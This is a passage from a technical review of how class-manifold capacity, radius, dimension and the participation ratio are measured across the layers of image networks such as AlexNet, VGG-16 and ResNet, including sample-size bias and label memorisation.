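The simulation also fails if the classes are not separable using all the recorded neurons, because n_c then does not exist. P unstructured classes of M images each need about PM/2 dimensions to be separable. For 50 classes of 100 images, this is 2,500, which is below the 4,096 neurons that Cohen and colleagues recorded, but for 50 full classes of 1,000 images it is 25,000. Real classes behave much like unstructured ones in early layers, so the simulation works there only for the smaller classes, which Cohen and colleagues used to compare theory with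 simulation.

### How well theory and simulation agree

Cohen and colleagues found that mean-field and simulated capacity agreed for photographs in AlexNet and VGG-16. The two also agreed for smooth manifolds in AlexNet, at several levels of variation. Both calculations used the same neurons, so this comparison tests the theory and not the sampling. The two do not always agree, as the overestimates in the self-supervised ResNet-50 showed.

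In separate checks of sample size, simulated capacity changed only modestly with the number of classes, P, and seemed to level off at about 50 classes. Some dependence is expected when P is small, because the theory assumes that P is much larger than the number of directions the centres share.

The manifold radius and dimension changed little once the sample contained more than several hundred neurons, so a researcher can measure a huge layer from a small part of it. The mean-field formula does not include the number of neurons, N, so the sample gives the right capacity if it preserves the shapes of the manifolds. Cohen and colleagues therefore drew 4,096 neurons at random from each layer and used that set throughout. This is every neuron in AlexNet's last hidden layer but a small fraction of those in an early convolutional layer.

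Sampling neurons and projecting onto random directions gave very similar simulated capacities, except when activity was very sparse. Suppose each image activates only 100 of a layer's 100,000 neurons. A random sample of 1,000 neurons contains one of those 100 on average, and about 37 per cent of images activate none of the sampled neurons. The sampled activation vectors for those images are zero, so no hyperplane through the origin can put them strictly on either side. A random projection avoids this because every direction combines all the neurons, which makes it safer for ReLU layers, whose outputs are often mostly zeros.

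The number of images matters more than the number of classes or neurons. Adding an image to a class can enlarge its convex hull but never shrink it, so capacity falls or stays the same. For smooth manifolds, Cohen and colleagues could generate more views until capacity approximately levelled off. Capacity is not guaranteed to level off for photographs, because the next one may always be more unusual than the rest.

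Using too few images also distorts the centre correlation. The average of M images differs from the true class centre by a random error whose squared length is the total within-class variance divided by M. Suppose that, after the overall mean is subtracted, this variance is ten times the squared length of each centre. With 50 images per class, the error adds 20 per cent to each centre's squared length. The errors of different classes are unrelated, so a true cosine of 0.6 between two centres becomes 0.5. With 1,000 images per class, it becomes 0.594. A layer with more within-class variation can therefore appear to have less correlated centres.

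### The control with shuffled labels

Cohen and colleagues repeated the analysis on their shuffled classes, keeping the same images, neurons and class sizes, to find out how much of a result depends on the classes. In a trained AlexNet, the capacity, radius and dimension of the shuffled classes were nearly constant from layer to layer. They were also close to the values for real classes in the pixel representation, which therefore groups images by class barely better than chance.

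For M random points per class, Cohen and colleagues derived the expected values

R = √(π − 1) ≈ 1.46 and D = πM/(2(π − 1)) ≈ 0.73M.

Substituting these values into the approximation α ≈ (1 + 1/R²)/D gives 2/M, the known capacity of unstructured classes. The expected dimension is about 73 with 100 images per class and about 147 with 200. If an early layer measured with 100 images per class has a manifold dimension near 73, that number therefore mostly reflects the sample size and provides little information about the classes.

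Cohen and colleagues normalised capacity by dividing it by 2/M, the capacity for random points, where M is the number of images per class (or the average, when class sizes differed). A result of 1 means no class structure, and a result of 4 means the layer can separate four times as many classes as it could if the images were grouped at random. Dividing by the measured capacity of shuffled classes instead would account for structure shared by all the images, which the formula for random points ignores.

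Normalising can change which set of images looks better. The high-scoring images had a higher capacity than the full classes, as expected for smaller and less varied clouds, but the full classes improved more relative to 2/M. Part of that difference may be arithmetic. If a class's capacity has levelled off at 0.05, dividing by 2/M gives 1.25 for 50 images and 25 for 1,000. Normalised values show how far a layer is from chance, but they can't be compared between studies that use different numbers of images.

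The pooled participation ratio is computed without class labels, so shuffling them doesn't change it and the shuffled control is uninformative. The control is useful for the within-class ratio. If shuffling barely changes that ratio, the number of directions within a class is not specific to the class.

### What counts as a point in a convolutional layer

The researcher has to turn a convolutional layer's maps into one or more vectors per image, and there are three common ways to do so:

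- Flattening treats every position in every map as a separate neuron. A layer with 256 channels on a 6 by 6 grid then gives one vector of 9,216 numbers per image. Cohen and colleagues sampled their neurons from this full set.
- Averaging over positions leaves one number per channel, so each image gives a vector of 256 numbers.
- Counting each position as a sample gives 36 vectors of 256 numbers for each image.

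Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) use the last method in *InTrain* to score untrained network designs. They compute each layer's participation ratio from a batch of synthetic inputs, reasoning that channels represent distinct features. With this method, the ratio cannot exceed the number of channels.

These choices can change the participation ratio by a factor of more than a hundred. Suppose the values at each position of the 6 by 6 grid vary independently along 100 directions, with a variance of 1 in each. Suppose also that each image shifts all 36 positions together along five other directions, with a variance of 0.5 in each. The participation ratios are then:

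| Method | Data from 50 images | Ratio with unlimited images | Ratio measured from 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flatten the maps | 50 vectors of 9,216 numbers | 2,608 | 48 |
| Average over positions | 50 vectors of 256 numbers | 21 | 15 |
| Count positions as samples | 1,800 vectors of 256 numbers | 104 | 98 |

Flattening counts the independent variation separately at each position, which gives 3,600 directions. Averaging over positions divides the independent variance by 36 but leaves the shared variance unchanged, so the five shared directions dominate. Counting positions as samples mixes differences between images with differences between parts of the same image, and the latter account for most of the variance here.

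With only 50 images, the flattened ratio drops from the highest of the three to below the ratio for separate positions, because 50 points span at most 49 directions. The 1,800 position vectors do not have this limit, but they are not independent observations, because they come from only 50 photographs and neighbouring positions in a real map tend to be similar.

The choice also affects capacity. If each position is a sample, every patch of a photograph must fall on the correct side of the hyperplane, including patches of grass or sky that appear in several classes. This is much harder than classifying whole images, so flattening or averaging suits capacity better.

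*Size Matters* (2021) deals with the same problem for linear probes, which are linear classifiers trained on the activations of one layer while the network stays fixed. Earlier work had averaged each map fully or sampled the maps at random. *Size Matters* instead averages each map down to a 4 by 4 grid, a compromise that keeps rough information about position. With 256 channels, this leaves 4,096 numbers per image.

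### Why small samples lower the participation ratio

Chun and colleagues derived a simple approximation for the participation ratio measured from M images and N neurons:

1/PR_measured ≈ 1/M + 1/N + 1/PR_true.

For a pooled participation ratio, M is the total number of images. The smallest of the three quantities has the most influence on the measured ratio, so if M is the smallest, the ratio may mainly reflect the number of images.

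The term 1/M comes from comparing images with themselves. As explained earlier, the ratio equals the squared average of the images' squared lengths, divided by the average squared dot product over all pairs. Suppose there are 50 centred images, each of length 1, and the true ratio is 100. The squared dot product between two different images is then 0.01 on average, but it is 1 between an image and itself. Of the 2,500 ordered pairs, 50 are of an image with itself. The average is therefore

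(50 × 1 + 2,450 × 0.01)/2,500 = 0.0298,

and the measured ratio is 1/0.0298, or about 34.

The term 1/N has a similar origin. A dot product is a sum over N neurons, so squaring it gives N² products. N of these multiply a neuron's term by itself, so they cannot be negative. They therefore don't cancel out as the other products can for unrelated images, which makes the images seem more alike than they are. With 4,096 neurons this effect is small, and it lowers the result in the example only to about 33.

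The approximation gives the following values for 4,096 sampled neurons:

| True ratio | Measured with 50 images | Measured with 500 images | Measured with 5,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.3 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| 100 | 33 | 82 | 96 |
| 1,000 | 47 | 308 | 692 |

With 50 images, layers with true participation ratios of 100 and 1,000 have measured ratios of 33 and 47, so a plot of the measured ratio would show little of the tenfold difference between them. The bias is much smaller when the true ratio is low, so it lowers the peaks of a layer profile more than the troughs.

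The formula assumes that M, N and the true ratio are large and that images have similar lengths after centring, as do neurons. Chun and colleagues also give a version for unequal lengths. It replaces M with Mψ, where ψ is the square of the images' mean squared length, divided by the mean of the fourth powers of their lengths. If a quarter of the images produce equally strong responses and the rest produce almost none, ψ is about 0.25, and 50 images count as only 12 or 13. The corresponding factor for neurons can be well below 1 in a ReLU layer where many neurons are nearly silent, which is another reason to prefer random projections.

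Unequal lengths can reverse the order of two layers. Suppose one layer has a true ratio of 200 and images of equal length, while the next has a true ratio of 400 and squared lengths with a standard deviation of half their mean. For the second layer, ψ is 0.8. With 50 images and 4,096 neurons, the measured ratios are about 40 and 36, so the dimension seems to fall although it has doubled. Using the same number of images in every layer does not prevent this.

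Solving the simple formula for the true participation ratio is also unsafe, because any small departure from the assumptions has a large effect on the answer. With 50 images, a measured ratio of 47 corresponds to a true ratio of about 970, and a measured ratio of 48 corresponds to about 1,700.

### A corrected estimator

Chun and colleagues remove the bias by leaving out the terms that pair an image or a neuron with itself. In the example with 50 images of length 1, the average over the 2,450 ordered pairs of different images is 0.01, which gives the true ratio of 100. The estimate can exceed 49, the number of directions that 50 centred points span, because it is based on the typical angle between images, not on a count of directions. Fifty images provide 1,225 different pairs, ignoring order, so this average can be fairly precise.

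The full estimator is more complicated because the true mean activation vector is unknown. Subtracting the sample mean would bring every image into every dot product and reintroduce the bias. Chun and colleagues therefore expand the centred formula into separate averages, the longest of which involves four different images and two different neurons. They rewrite these averages as ordinary sums that can be computed efficiently, so for large samples the method takes about as long as the uncorrected one.

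Some versions correct only for the sampling of images or only for the sampling of neurons. A researcher who records every neuron in a layer needs to correct only for the sampling of images. Another version applies when the data are sampled from a larger matrix of known size, such as 4,096 neurons from a layer of 100,000.

The method assumes that images and neurons are drawn independently at random, but it does not require activations to follow a Gaussian or any other particular distribution. The images that a network classifies most confidently are not a random sample of their class, so a corrected ratio computed from them describes only images of that kind. Counting neighbouring positions in a feature map as separate samples also violates the independence assumption. Chun and colleagues suggest weighting the samples when some kinds of image or neuron are over-represented, but the weights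 must be known.

The corrected estimate is still biased because its numerator and denominator are each unbiased but their ratio is not. This remaining bias is proportional to the true ratio divided by the sample size, and it disappears to leading order in some symmetrical cases. The uncorrected estimate's bias has an additional term that grows with the square of the true ratio. With very few images, the corrected denominator can be close to zero or negative, which makes the estimate meaningless.

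Chun and colleagues tested the estimator on artificial data with a true participation ratio of 50 and added noise. They varied the number of images while keeping 100 neurons, and varied the number of neurons while keeping 200 images. The corrected estimate stayed close to 50 over a wide range, with a slight bias in the smallest samples. For 200 images and 100 neurons, the approximate formula predicts an uncorrected ratio of only about 29, even without noise.

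They also used recordings of responses to natural images from the mouse visual cortex, two areas of the macaque visual cortex and the human inferior temporal cortex. The true ratios are unknown, so they tested whether a small part of each dataset gave the same estimate as the whole. The corrected estimate varied least with sample size in all four datasets. This shows that it is stable, but it could still be wrong if the recorded neurons were unrepresentative.

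A test on Llama 3, a language model, is closer to the situation in an image classifier. Chun and colleagues recorded 4,096 neurons per layer for 483 sentences in each of nine languages. With only a tenth of the sentences, about 48, the uncorrected ratio was far too low in every layer. It still rose towards the middle layers and fell again, which is roughly the right profile, but it hid differences between layers that the corrected ratio showed. Correcting for sentences alone worked as well as correcting for both sentences and neurons, as expected when all the neurons are available. Chun and colleagues did not test the estimator on a convolutional network.

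The correction applies only to the participation ratio. The manifold dimension D still depends on the number of images because the anchor points come from the convex hull of a finite sample. The practical check for D and capacity is to repeat the calculation with more images and see whether the values level off.

### What a study needs to report

Stephenson and colleagues used 50 images per class, while Cohen and colleagues used about 100 in their smaller clouds. A capacity of 0.06 is 1.5 times the value for unstructured classes in the first case and 3 times in the second. To make such numbers comparable, a study should report:

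- the number of classes, the number of images per class, and how it chose the images, including whether the network had seen them in training. Chou and colleagues, for instance, used test images in their 2025 paper;
- where in each layer it recorded the activations, in particular whether before or after the ReLU, and how it turned convolutional maps into vectors;
- the number of neurons in the layer, and the number of sampled neurons or random directions;
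- whether it subtracted the overall mean or rescaled the neurons, and how many shared centre directions it removed;
- which capacity formula and which definitions of radius and dimension it used, with a simulated capacity for at least a few layers;
- the results for shuffled labels, in absolute units as well as any normalised form;
- whether the participation ratio is within-class or pooled, whether it is corrected for sample size, and how it changes when the number of images is halved.

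## What changes between the first and last layers of a trained network?

In pixel space, photographs of one class are almost as scattered as photographs picked at random. By the last hidden layer of a trained network, a linear readout needs far fewer neurons to separate the classes. Cohen and colleagues first followed this change through whole networks, in a study released as a preprint in 2019 and published in a journal in 2020. In AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, capacity rose from the first layer to the last, while manifold dimension, manifold radius and centre correlation fell. Chung had already found, in a smaller analysis in a 2017 thesis, that GoogLeNet changes object manifolds towards higher capacity.

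### Photographs of one class

The clearest figures are for AlexNet and the high-scoring tenth of each class.

| | Start of the network | Last hidden layer | Random points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold dimension | above 80 | about 20 | 73 for 100 images, 95 for 130 |
| Manifold radius | above 1.4 | 0.8 | 1.46 |
| Capacity relative to random points | about 1 | roughly 10 | 1 |

The starting values are close to those for random points, so the starting dimension mostly reflects the sample size.

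The fall in dimension accounts for most of the rise in capacity. Putting the rounded values from the table into the full ball formula gives:

| Dimension | Radius | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 1.4 | 0.019 |
| 80 | 0.8 | 0.031 |
| 20 | 1.4 | 0.074 |
| 20 | 0.8 | 0.119 |

The smaller radius alone multiplies capacity by about 1.7, and the lower dimension alone by about 3.9. Cohen and colleagues made a similar comparison in every layer, using balls with that layer's dimension but the pixel layer's radius. These balls reached 90 per cent of the full capacity in early layers and 55 per cent in the last ones. The 90 per cent figure is not very informative, because the radius has hardly changed in the early layers. The capacity of balls with each layer's radius but the pixel layer's dimension improved only slightly.

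Centre correlation fell with depth in all three networks. The published radius already includes part of this effect, so its fall from 1.4 to 0.8 may come partly from less correlated centres as well as from tighter classes. Correlation between the classes' axes of variation also fell with depth, but this had little effect on capacity.

Capacity rose modestly over most of the early layers and then steeply near the end, typically after the last block of convolutions. It was higher in VGG-16 than in AlexNet and highest in residual networks, the same order as their accuracy on ImageNet. The late rise was also most pronounced in residual networks. In ResNet-50, some of this rise may come from averaging each feature map before the readout, which removes variation across positions in the image.

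The change depends on training. In an AlexNet with random weights, capacity, dimension and radius improved very little from layer to layer, and centre correlation stayed high. The change also depends on grouping the images by class, since the trained weights did not produce it in the control with shuffled classes.

### One image, shifted or sheared

Cohen and colleagues used the smooth manifolds to control how much each object varied. They took ImageNet photographs of 64 by 64 pixels, each from a different class, with the object filling the middle three quarters of each. They then shifted or sheared each photograph horizontally, vertically or both, moving the object's corners by up to 16 pixels. They used 128 photographs for manifolds with one kind of movement and 64 for manifolds with two.

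Capacity again rose most in the last layers, and the gain grew faster than the manifolds' variation. For the widest manifolds, capacity was almost 100 times higher in the last layer than in the pixel layer. The ratio is this large partly because wide shifts leave the pixel layer with very little capacity.

The early layers had a much more visible effect on shifted images than on photographs of a class. Their dimension dropped sharply right after the pixel layer. A shift of a few pixels moves every fine edge onto different pixels, so the activation vector passes through many directions as the image moves. The first convolution combines neighbouring pixels, which averages out much of this variation.

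The radius of the smooth manifolds fell in the first layer, stayed roughly level through the other convolutional layers, and fell again in the fully connected ones. The radius of manifolds made up of photographs of a class fell at a roughly even rate throughout. Cohen and colleagues suggested that small local filters can handle a shift or a shear straight away, while the differences between photographs of a class require the more complex features of later layers. Shift symmetry also limits convolutional layers but not fully connected ones, and this difference may contribute to the steep rise in capacity at the end.

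Allowing both horizontal and vertical shifts, instead of just one, raised a manifold's dimension but left its radius about the same. For radii up to 1, the dimension with both shifts was the sum of the dimensions for each shift alone. For larger radii, it was more than the sum. If each shift alone gives the same dimension, allowing both therefore cuts capacity by about half or more.

### Single operations and whole blocks

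Cohen and colleagues also compared the manifolds before and after both individual operations and repeated sequences of operations in AlexNet and VGG-16. They did the same for the blocks of ResNet-50.

| Operation | Radius | Dimension | Centre correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | usually falls | usually rises | usually falls |
| Max pooling | falls | falls | usually rises |
| Convolution or fully connected step alone | no clear pattern | no clear pattern | no clear pattern |
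| Convolution and ReLU, once or more, then max pooling | tends to fall | tends to fall | falls |
| Fully connected step, then ReLU | falls | falls | may rise |
| Residual block in ResNet-50 | falls | falls | falls |

A ReLU can lower centre correlation and raise dimension at the same time. For example, if two activation vectors in a wide layer have Gaussian values before the ReLU, with mean 0 and a correlation of 0.8 across neurons, their correlation after the ReLU is about 0.75 once the average output is subtracted. A correlation of 0.5 becomes 0.43, and one of −0.8 becomes −0.43. Negative correlations shrink the most because the ReLU replaces all negative values with zero, so two opposite vectors are no longer opposite.

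If the two vectors are class centres, the centre correlation falls. Roughly the same calculation applies to the deviations of two images from their class centre. These deviations become closer to perpendicular, so the participation ratio rises.

Max pooling has the opposite drawback. If a filter produces the values (4, 0) at two neighbouring positions for one image and (0, 4) for another, the two vectors are perpendicular, but pooling reduces both to the single value 4. This makes the class manifold smaller when the images are two views of the same object, but it makes classes more alike when the images come from different ones. Whether pooling helps therefore depends on which patterns the preceding filters respond to.

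The trained weights matter even though a convolution alone has no consistent effect. An untrained network has the same ReLUs and pooling steps, but their opposing effects bring little net improvement. Training adjusts the filters so that the operations together reduce manifold radius and dimension, and usually centre correlation.

*Dimensionality compression and expansion in Deep Neural Networks* (Recanatesi, Advani and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar pattern in estimates of intrinsic dimension. In its networks, ReLUs multiplied the estimate by about 1.16 on average, with a spread of 0.19, and the reductions came mainly from the weights applied before the ReLU.

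The opposing effects of ReLU and pooling may also explain why dimension does not fall steadily with depth. Dimension can increase across consecutive convolutional layers with no pooling between them, such as the third, fourth and fifth layers of AlexNet.

### Dimension rises before it falls

In the networks that Cohen and colleagues studied, manifold dimension rose in the intermediate layers and then fell towards the end, for both photographs and smooth manifolds. The participation ratio also rose in the intermediate layers. Two other studies from 2019 found that estimates of intrinsic dimension rose and then fell.

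In *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks* (2019), Ansuini, Laio and colleagues applied the TwoNN estimator to 14 ImageNet networks from the AlexNet, VGG and ResNet families. They estimated the dimension separately for 500 images from each of the seven largest classes, then averaged the results. In the VGG networks and ResNets, the estimated dimension rose to between 100 and 120 about 20 to 40 per cent of the way through the network, then fell, often to about ten in the output layer. The rise was weaker in AlexNet. Because TwoNN underestimates high dimensions, Ansuini and colleagues treated values above about 20 as lower bounds.

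Two other measurements pooled images of different objects. The first used 1,440 computer-generated images of 40 objects, in a VGG-16 retrained to recognise those objects. The estimate rose at the first pooling layer and then fell steadily, reaching about 19 at the fourth pooling layer, which has about 100,000 neurons. The second used about 2,000 images from all the ImageNet classes and gave estimates between 12 and 25 for the last hidden layers of the 14 networks.

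Recanatesi and colleagues studied two smaller networks, one that classified Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing) and a ResNet for CIFAR-10. They estimated the dimension of each class with two methods and averaged over the ten classes. The local method uses distances between nearest neighbours, as TwoNN does. The global method links each image to its 20 nearest neighbours, measures distances along these links, and finds the dimension of the sphere whose distances match best. Both estimates rose in the early layers and fell in the later ones. Doubling the number of neurons in every layer of the Fashion-MNIST network changed the estimates only slightly, so the rise and fall does not simply follow layer width.

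| Study | Dimension measured | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | Manifold dimension from anchor points | One class, or one warped photograph, at a time |
| Ansuini and colleagues | Intrinsic dimension (TwoNN) | One class at a time for the 14 profiles, pooled for the 40 objects and the comparison of last hidden layers |
| Recanatesi and colleagues | Local and global intrinsic dimension | One class at a time |

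The studies disagree about untrained networks. Ansuini and colleagues found that intrinsic dimension stayed nearly flat across the layers of a VGG-16 with random weights. In the untrained networks of Recanatesi and colleagues, the local estimate of dimension rose through the convolutional layers and fell through the fully connected ones. In their untrained ResNet, which is almost entirely convolutional, it rose through nearly all the layers. The early rise in trained networks may therefore come partly from the architecture as well as from training.

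The two studies' results are more consistent for the final layers, where training lowered the estimate in both. The exception was the global estimate for the CIFAR-10 ResNet, which training raised in every layer.

### What the early rise measures

Schulte and Rügamer proved that the rise cannot be an increase in true intrinsic dimension. An experiment by Ansuini and colleagues suggests another explanation. They added a random amount of brightness to each image in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, using the same amount for every pixel in an image. The images then differed mainly along one direction, and the estimated dimension of the input fell from about 13 to about 3. A small network trained on these images still reached 98 per cent accuracy. The estimate now rose and then fell across its layers, although the same kind of network had shown no early rise on the original digits.

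On this account, photographs also vary strongly in brightness, contrast and other properties that have little to do with their class. The first layers weaken this variation, so differences it had masked begin to affect the estimated dimension. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) explains the rise similarly. In its own artificial data, the estimated dimension fell steadily with depth.

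The participation ratio responds in the same way. In the earlier example with one eigenvalue of 100 and a hundred eigenvalues of 1, the ratio is 3.96. A layer that reduces the largest eigenvalue to 1 raises the ratio to 101 without adding any variation.

Schulte and Rügamer calculated the entropy of the covariance eigenvalues, which is high when the variance spreads evenly over many directions. In convolutional networks, vision transformers and language models, this entropy rose and fell with depth much as estimates of intrinsic dimension did. They concluded that these estimates probably reflect the spread of variance over linear directions. If so, the participation ratio measures the same change more directly.

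One result fits Schulte and Rügamer's explanation less well. Ansuini and colleagues counted the principal components needed to explain 90 per cent of the variance. In the last hidden layer of VGG-16 the count was about 200, while the TwoNN estimate of intrinsic dimension was about 18. The count had much the same profile across layers in trained and untrained networks, but the TwoNN profile changed greatly with training. They took this as evidence that class manifolds are strongly curved, and that networks reduce the manifolds' intrinsic dimension without necessarily flattening them. However, the component count can include many weak directions that barely affect entropy or the participation ratio, so it is not a close test of the explanation.

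### Later measurements

*Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle*, from September 2026, repeated the measurement with three estimators on AlexNet, VGG-16, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, again using single ImageNet classes with 500 images each. All three estimates rose and then fell. The estimate from the study's own estimator peaked 22 to 24 per cent of the way through AlexNet and VGG-16, and 43 to 47 per cent of the way through the ResNets.

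The height of the peak is much less certain than its existence. The new estimator compares the distances and angles between neighbouring images with those in simulated balls of known dimension. The peak values were between 17 and 37 when the average angle had to match as well as the spread of angles, and between 115 and 248 when the calculation ignored differences in the average angle.

Other studies have followed class separation through the layers without measuring capacity. In *Exploring Learned Representations of Neural Networks with Principal Component Analysis*, Harley, Stinis and colleagues (2023) trained a linear classifier, a nearest-class-centre classifier and a ten-nearest-neighbour classifier on the output of each of the eight residual blocks in a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10. Accuracy increased steadily with depth for all three. The classifiers behaved differently up to the fourth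 block, but from the fifth onwards they performed almost identically and needed no more than ten principal components to match the network's own accuracy. Harley and colleagues inferred that the classes collapse towards their centres between the fourth and fifth blocks. The largest change can therefore come in the middle of a network that has only ten classes to separate.

*Diffusion Operator Geometry of Feedforward Representations* (2026) measures how often a random step between nearby images stays within the same class. For CIFAR-10, this share rose from about 0.15 in the first layers to 0.72 in the fourth stage, compared with 0.1 if the steps ignored class. For CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it rose from 0.02 to 0.14. Steps that left a CIFAR-100 class reached another class in the same broad category 1.3 times as often as expected by chance at the start of the network, and 2.1 times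 as often at the end. Classes can therefore become easier to tell apart while similar ones stay close together, which an average such as centre correlation would not show.

There is little evidence on newer designs. *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations* (2026) includes ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that borrows design choices from transformers. The study trained a linear probe for each ImageNet class at each layer to examine how smoothly the results changed with depth. The results changed irregularly for more classes in ConvNeXt than in other models, and its adjacent layers varied widely in how well one predicted the other. An average over classes could hide this irregularity. No capacity profiles appear to have been published for ConvNeXt or similar networks, so the late rise in capacity remains a finding about designs from 2012 to 2015.

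### Why a late rise does not make early layers idle

Capacity appears to rise late partly because growth by a constant factor adds more in each successive layer. If capacity grows a hundredfold over ten layers, by the same factor in each, the first five layers raise it from 1 to 10 units and the last five from 10 to 100, so 91 per cent of the increase occurs in the second half. A logarithmic axis would show equal steps. In the networks that Cohen and colleagues measured, the rise would probably still look late on such an axis, because dimension increases in the middle layers and holds capacity down.

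An early layer can also improve one property and worsen another, leaving capacity almost unchanged. For example, spherical classes with a centre correlation of 0.5, a dimension of 80 and a radius equal to the distance of their centres from the origin have a capacity of 0.0186. If one layer lowers the centre correlation to 0.2 but raises the dimension to 100, capacity falls to 0.0179, so the layer seems not to have helped. If the next layer then reduces the dimension to 60, capacity rises to 0.030. Without the earlier drop in correlation, it would have risen only to 0.025.

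Cohen and colleagues interpreted the late rise as the result of gradual improvements in several properties. Harley and colleagues found steady gains in accuracy across the early blocks of ResNet-18, which is consistent with this interpretation, though they used a different network and a much easier task. A capacity profile measures what a linear readout could do at each stage, but not how much the later layers depend on the earlier ones. To measure that, a researcher would have to change an early layer, for example by giving it random weights, retrain the layers after it, and see how much of the final capacity remains.

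## What do the measures show about training, including training on wrong labels?

The capacity profiles described so far come from networks that had finished training on correct labels. A large network can also learn random labels by memorising each training image. Researchers have measured capacity during this kind of training to find out which layers memorise, and found that a layer can have a high capacity for groups of images that have nothing in common.

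### Half of the labels scrambled

Stephenson and colleagues trained AlexNet, VGG-16 and an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 after giving half the training images a random label. The random labels stayed fixed, so the networks could learn them. Training lasted 1,000 epochs (passes through the training set) or until the network reproduced more than 99 per cent of the labels, right and wrong. Accuracy on test images peaked early and then fell as the networks learned the wrong labels.

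The researchers computed capacity at the epoch with the best test accuracy and again at the end, using 100 classes and 50 images per class. They analysed the scrambled images twice, once grouped by their random labels and once by their true classes. Unstructured groups of this size have a capacity of 2/50, or 0.04. The late layers of VGG-16 gave these results:

| Images | Grouped by | Capacity at the best epoch | Capacity at the end |
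|---|---|---|---|
| Training images with correct labels | True class | Rises with depth | Similar to the best epoch |
| Scrambled training images | Random label | Near 0.04 | Well above 0.04 |
| Scrambled training images | True class | Rises with depth | Lower than at the best epoch |
| Test images | True class | Rises with depth | Follows the scrambled images grouped by true class |

By the best epoch, the network had trained many times on some photographs of apples labelled "bicycle", but its layers still grouped them with the other apples. It even predicted the true label for many mislabelled images, although this counted as an error during training.

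By the end of training, from the twelfth of VGG-16's thirteen convolutional layers onwards, the random groups had a smaller radius and dimension and a higher capacity than before. The same layers lost capacity for the images' true classes, partly undoing the separation that earlier layers had achieved. The early layers barely changed between the two epochs, and their capacity for the random groups stayed near 0.04.

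ResNet-18 showed the same pattern, with the random groups becoming separable only in the last two of the layers analysed. A ResNet-18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, also showed the pattern, although it had not memorised all the labels after 1,000 epochs. The effect was weaker in AlexNet, which also took many more epochs to memorise CIFAR-100.

Stephenson and colleagues then tested the role of the late layers directly by resetting one layer at a time in the final VGG-16 to its weights from an earlier epoch. Resetting only the last convolutional layer brought test accuracy to more than 90 per cent of the best reached during training. The three fully connected layers after it kept their final weights, which therefore still worked well with the older features. In ResNet-18, resetting the last layer helped most when its weights returned to their random starting values.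 This probably works because skip connections carry earlier features past that layer.

### Why correct labels come first

The order in which a network learns follows from the gradient, which gives the direction and size of each change to the weights. Let φ(x) be the activation vector of image x in the last hidden layer, and φ̄ the average over all training images. For the readout weights of class α, Stephenson and colleagues derived

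gradient = average over x of (p_α(x) − y_α(x)) × (φ(x) − φ̄).

Here p_α(x) is the probability the network assigns to class α, and y_α(x) is 1 if the image is labelled α and 0 otherwise.

At the start of training, p_α(x) is almost the same for every image. Because the deviations φ(x) − φ̄ sum to zero, the part of the gradient with p_α nearly vanishes. The part with y_α is proportional to the average deviation of the images labelled α. These deviations add up if the images share features, but mostly cancel if the labels are random. With half of the CIFAR-100 labels scrambled, each random group has about 250 images, and the average of 250 unrelated deviations is about a sixteenth as long as a single one. The correctly labelled images therefore dominate early training. Gradient measurements confirmed this, and by the end of training the correctly labelled and mislabelled images contributed about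 equally.

This argument explains when memorisation starts better than where it happens. Stephenson and colleagues found that gradients in the early layers did not become small until well after the network had memorised the labels, so weak gradients do not seem to explain why these layers avoid memorising. The researchers did not explain why memorisation sets in so abruptly with depth.

The meaning of a capacity value therefore depends on the images and labels used to measure it. Measuring the final VGG-16 on its training images and training labels would show a steep rise in capacity in the last layers, much like that in a well-trained network, even though test accuracy had fallen. Correct labels do not remove the problem completely, because correctly labelled training images also ended with a higher capacity in the last layers than test images did. Measuring capacity on both training and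 test images is a simple check, since a large gap between them suggests memorisation.

### Capacity as a gauge of feature learning

A network can also fit its training data without changing its internal features much. Multiplying its output by a large fixed factor lets it fit the data with tiny changes to its weights, so the hidden layers stay close to their random starting point. Theorists call this lazy learning. With a small factor, the hidden layers have to change more, which theorists call rich learning.

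In their 2025 paper, Chou and colleagues varied this factor to test whether capacity can gauge how much a network has learned about a task. They trained VGG-11 and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and two-layer networks on artificial clouds of points, then measured the last hidden layer on test data. Capacity rose more when training was richer. They compared it with four other gauges:

- Test accuracy.
- Weight change, ‖W_t − W₀‖/‖W₀‖, where W₀ and W_t are the weights at the start and at epoch t.
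- The alignment between representation and labels. This compares a table of dot products between activation vectors with a table that records which images share a class.
- The alignment between the neural tangent kernel and labels. The neural tangent kernel is a similar table, but its entries compare how the network's outputs for two images respond to small changes in the weights.

Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, repeated the comparison on two-layer networks with five settings of the factor. N_crit, the critical number of neurons from the GLUE framework, is inversely proportional to capacity, and it gave the right order for all five settings throughout training. Test accuracy was nearly the same across the settings. The curves for weight change and tangent-kernel alignment crossed later in training, and the alignment between representation and labels sometimes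 gave the wrong order.

Weight change is a flawed gauge because weights can change a lot without making classes easier to separate. But the "right order" in this test is only the order of a training setting, not an independent measurement of how many useful features each network had learned. A theorem in the 2025 paper offers some further support for capacity. Chou and colleagues proved that after one step of training a very wide two-layer network with a fixed random readout, capacity increases with the size of the step, and accuracy increases with capacity. The proof covers only that first step, on simple artificial data with one informative direction.

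Capacity also shows what a network had before training, which measures of change cannot show. Chou and colleagues trained recurrent networks on simulated decision tasks from neuroscience, starting from connection matrices of different rank. All the networks reached about the same final capacity, but those that started with low-rank connections had a lower initial capacity and so gained more. Weight change alone would have identified them as the richer learners, but would not have shown that the others started with more of what the task required.

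### Stages that accuracy does not reveal

Radius and dimension show that networks can gain capacity in different ways. In the two-layer networks, moderately rich training reduced both. Very rich training reduced the dimension further but let the radius grow again. Capacity can still rise in that case, because the fall in dimension can outweigh the growth in radius. For example, if capacity is approximated as (1 + 1/R²)/D, where R is the radius and D is the dimension, a change from R = 0.8 and D = 20 to R = 1 and D = 12 raises it from about 0.13 to 0.17.

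Chou and colleagues also followed VGG-11 through ordinary training on CIFAR-10. Training and test accuracy levelled off quickly, but the geometry kept changing, in at least four stages:

1. Clustering: the class manifolds shrink.
2. Structuring: the centres and axes of different classes become more aligned.
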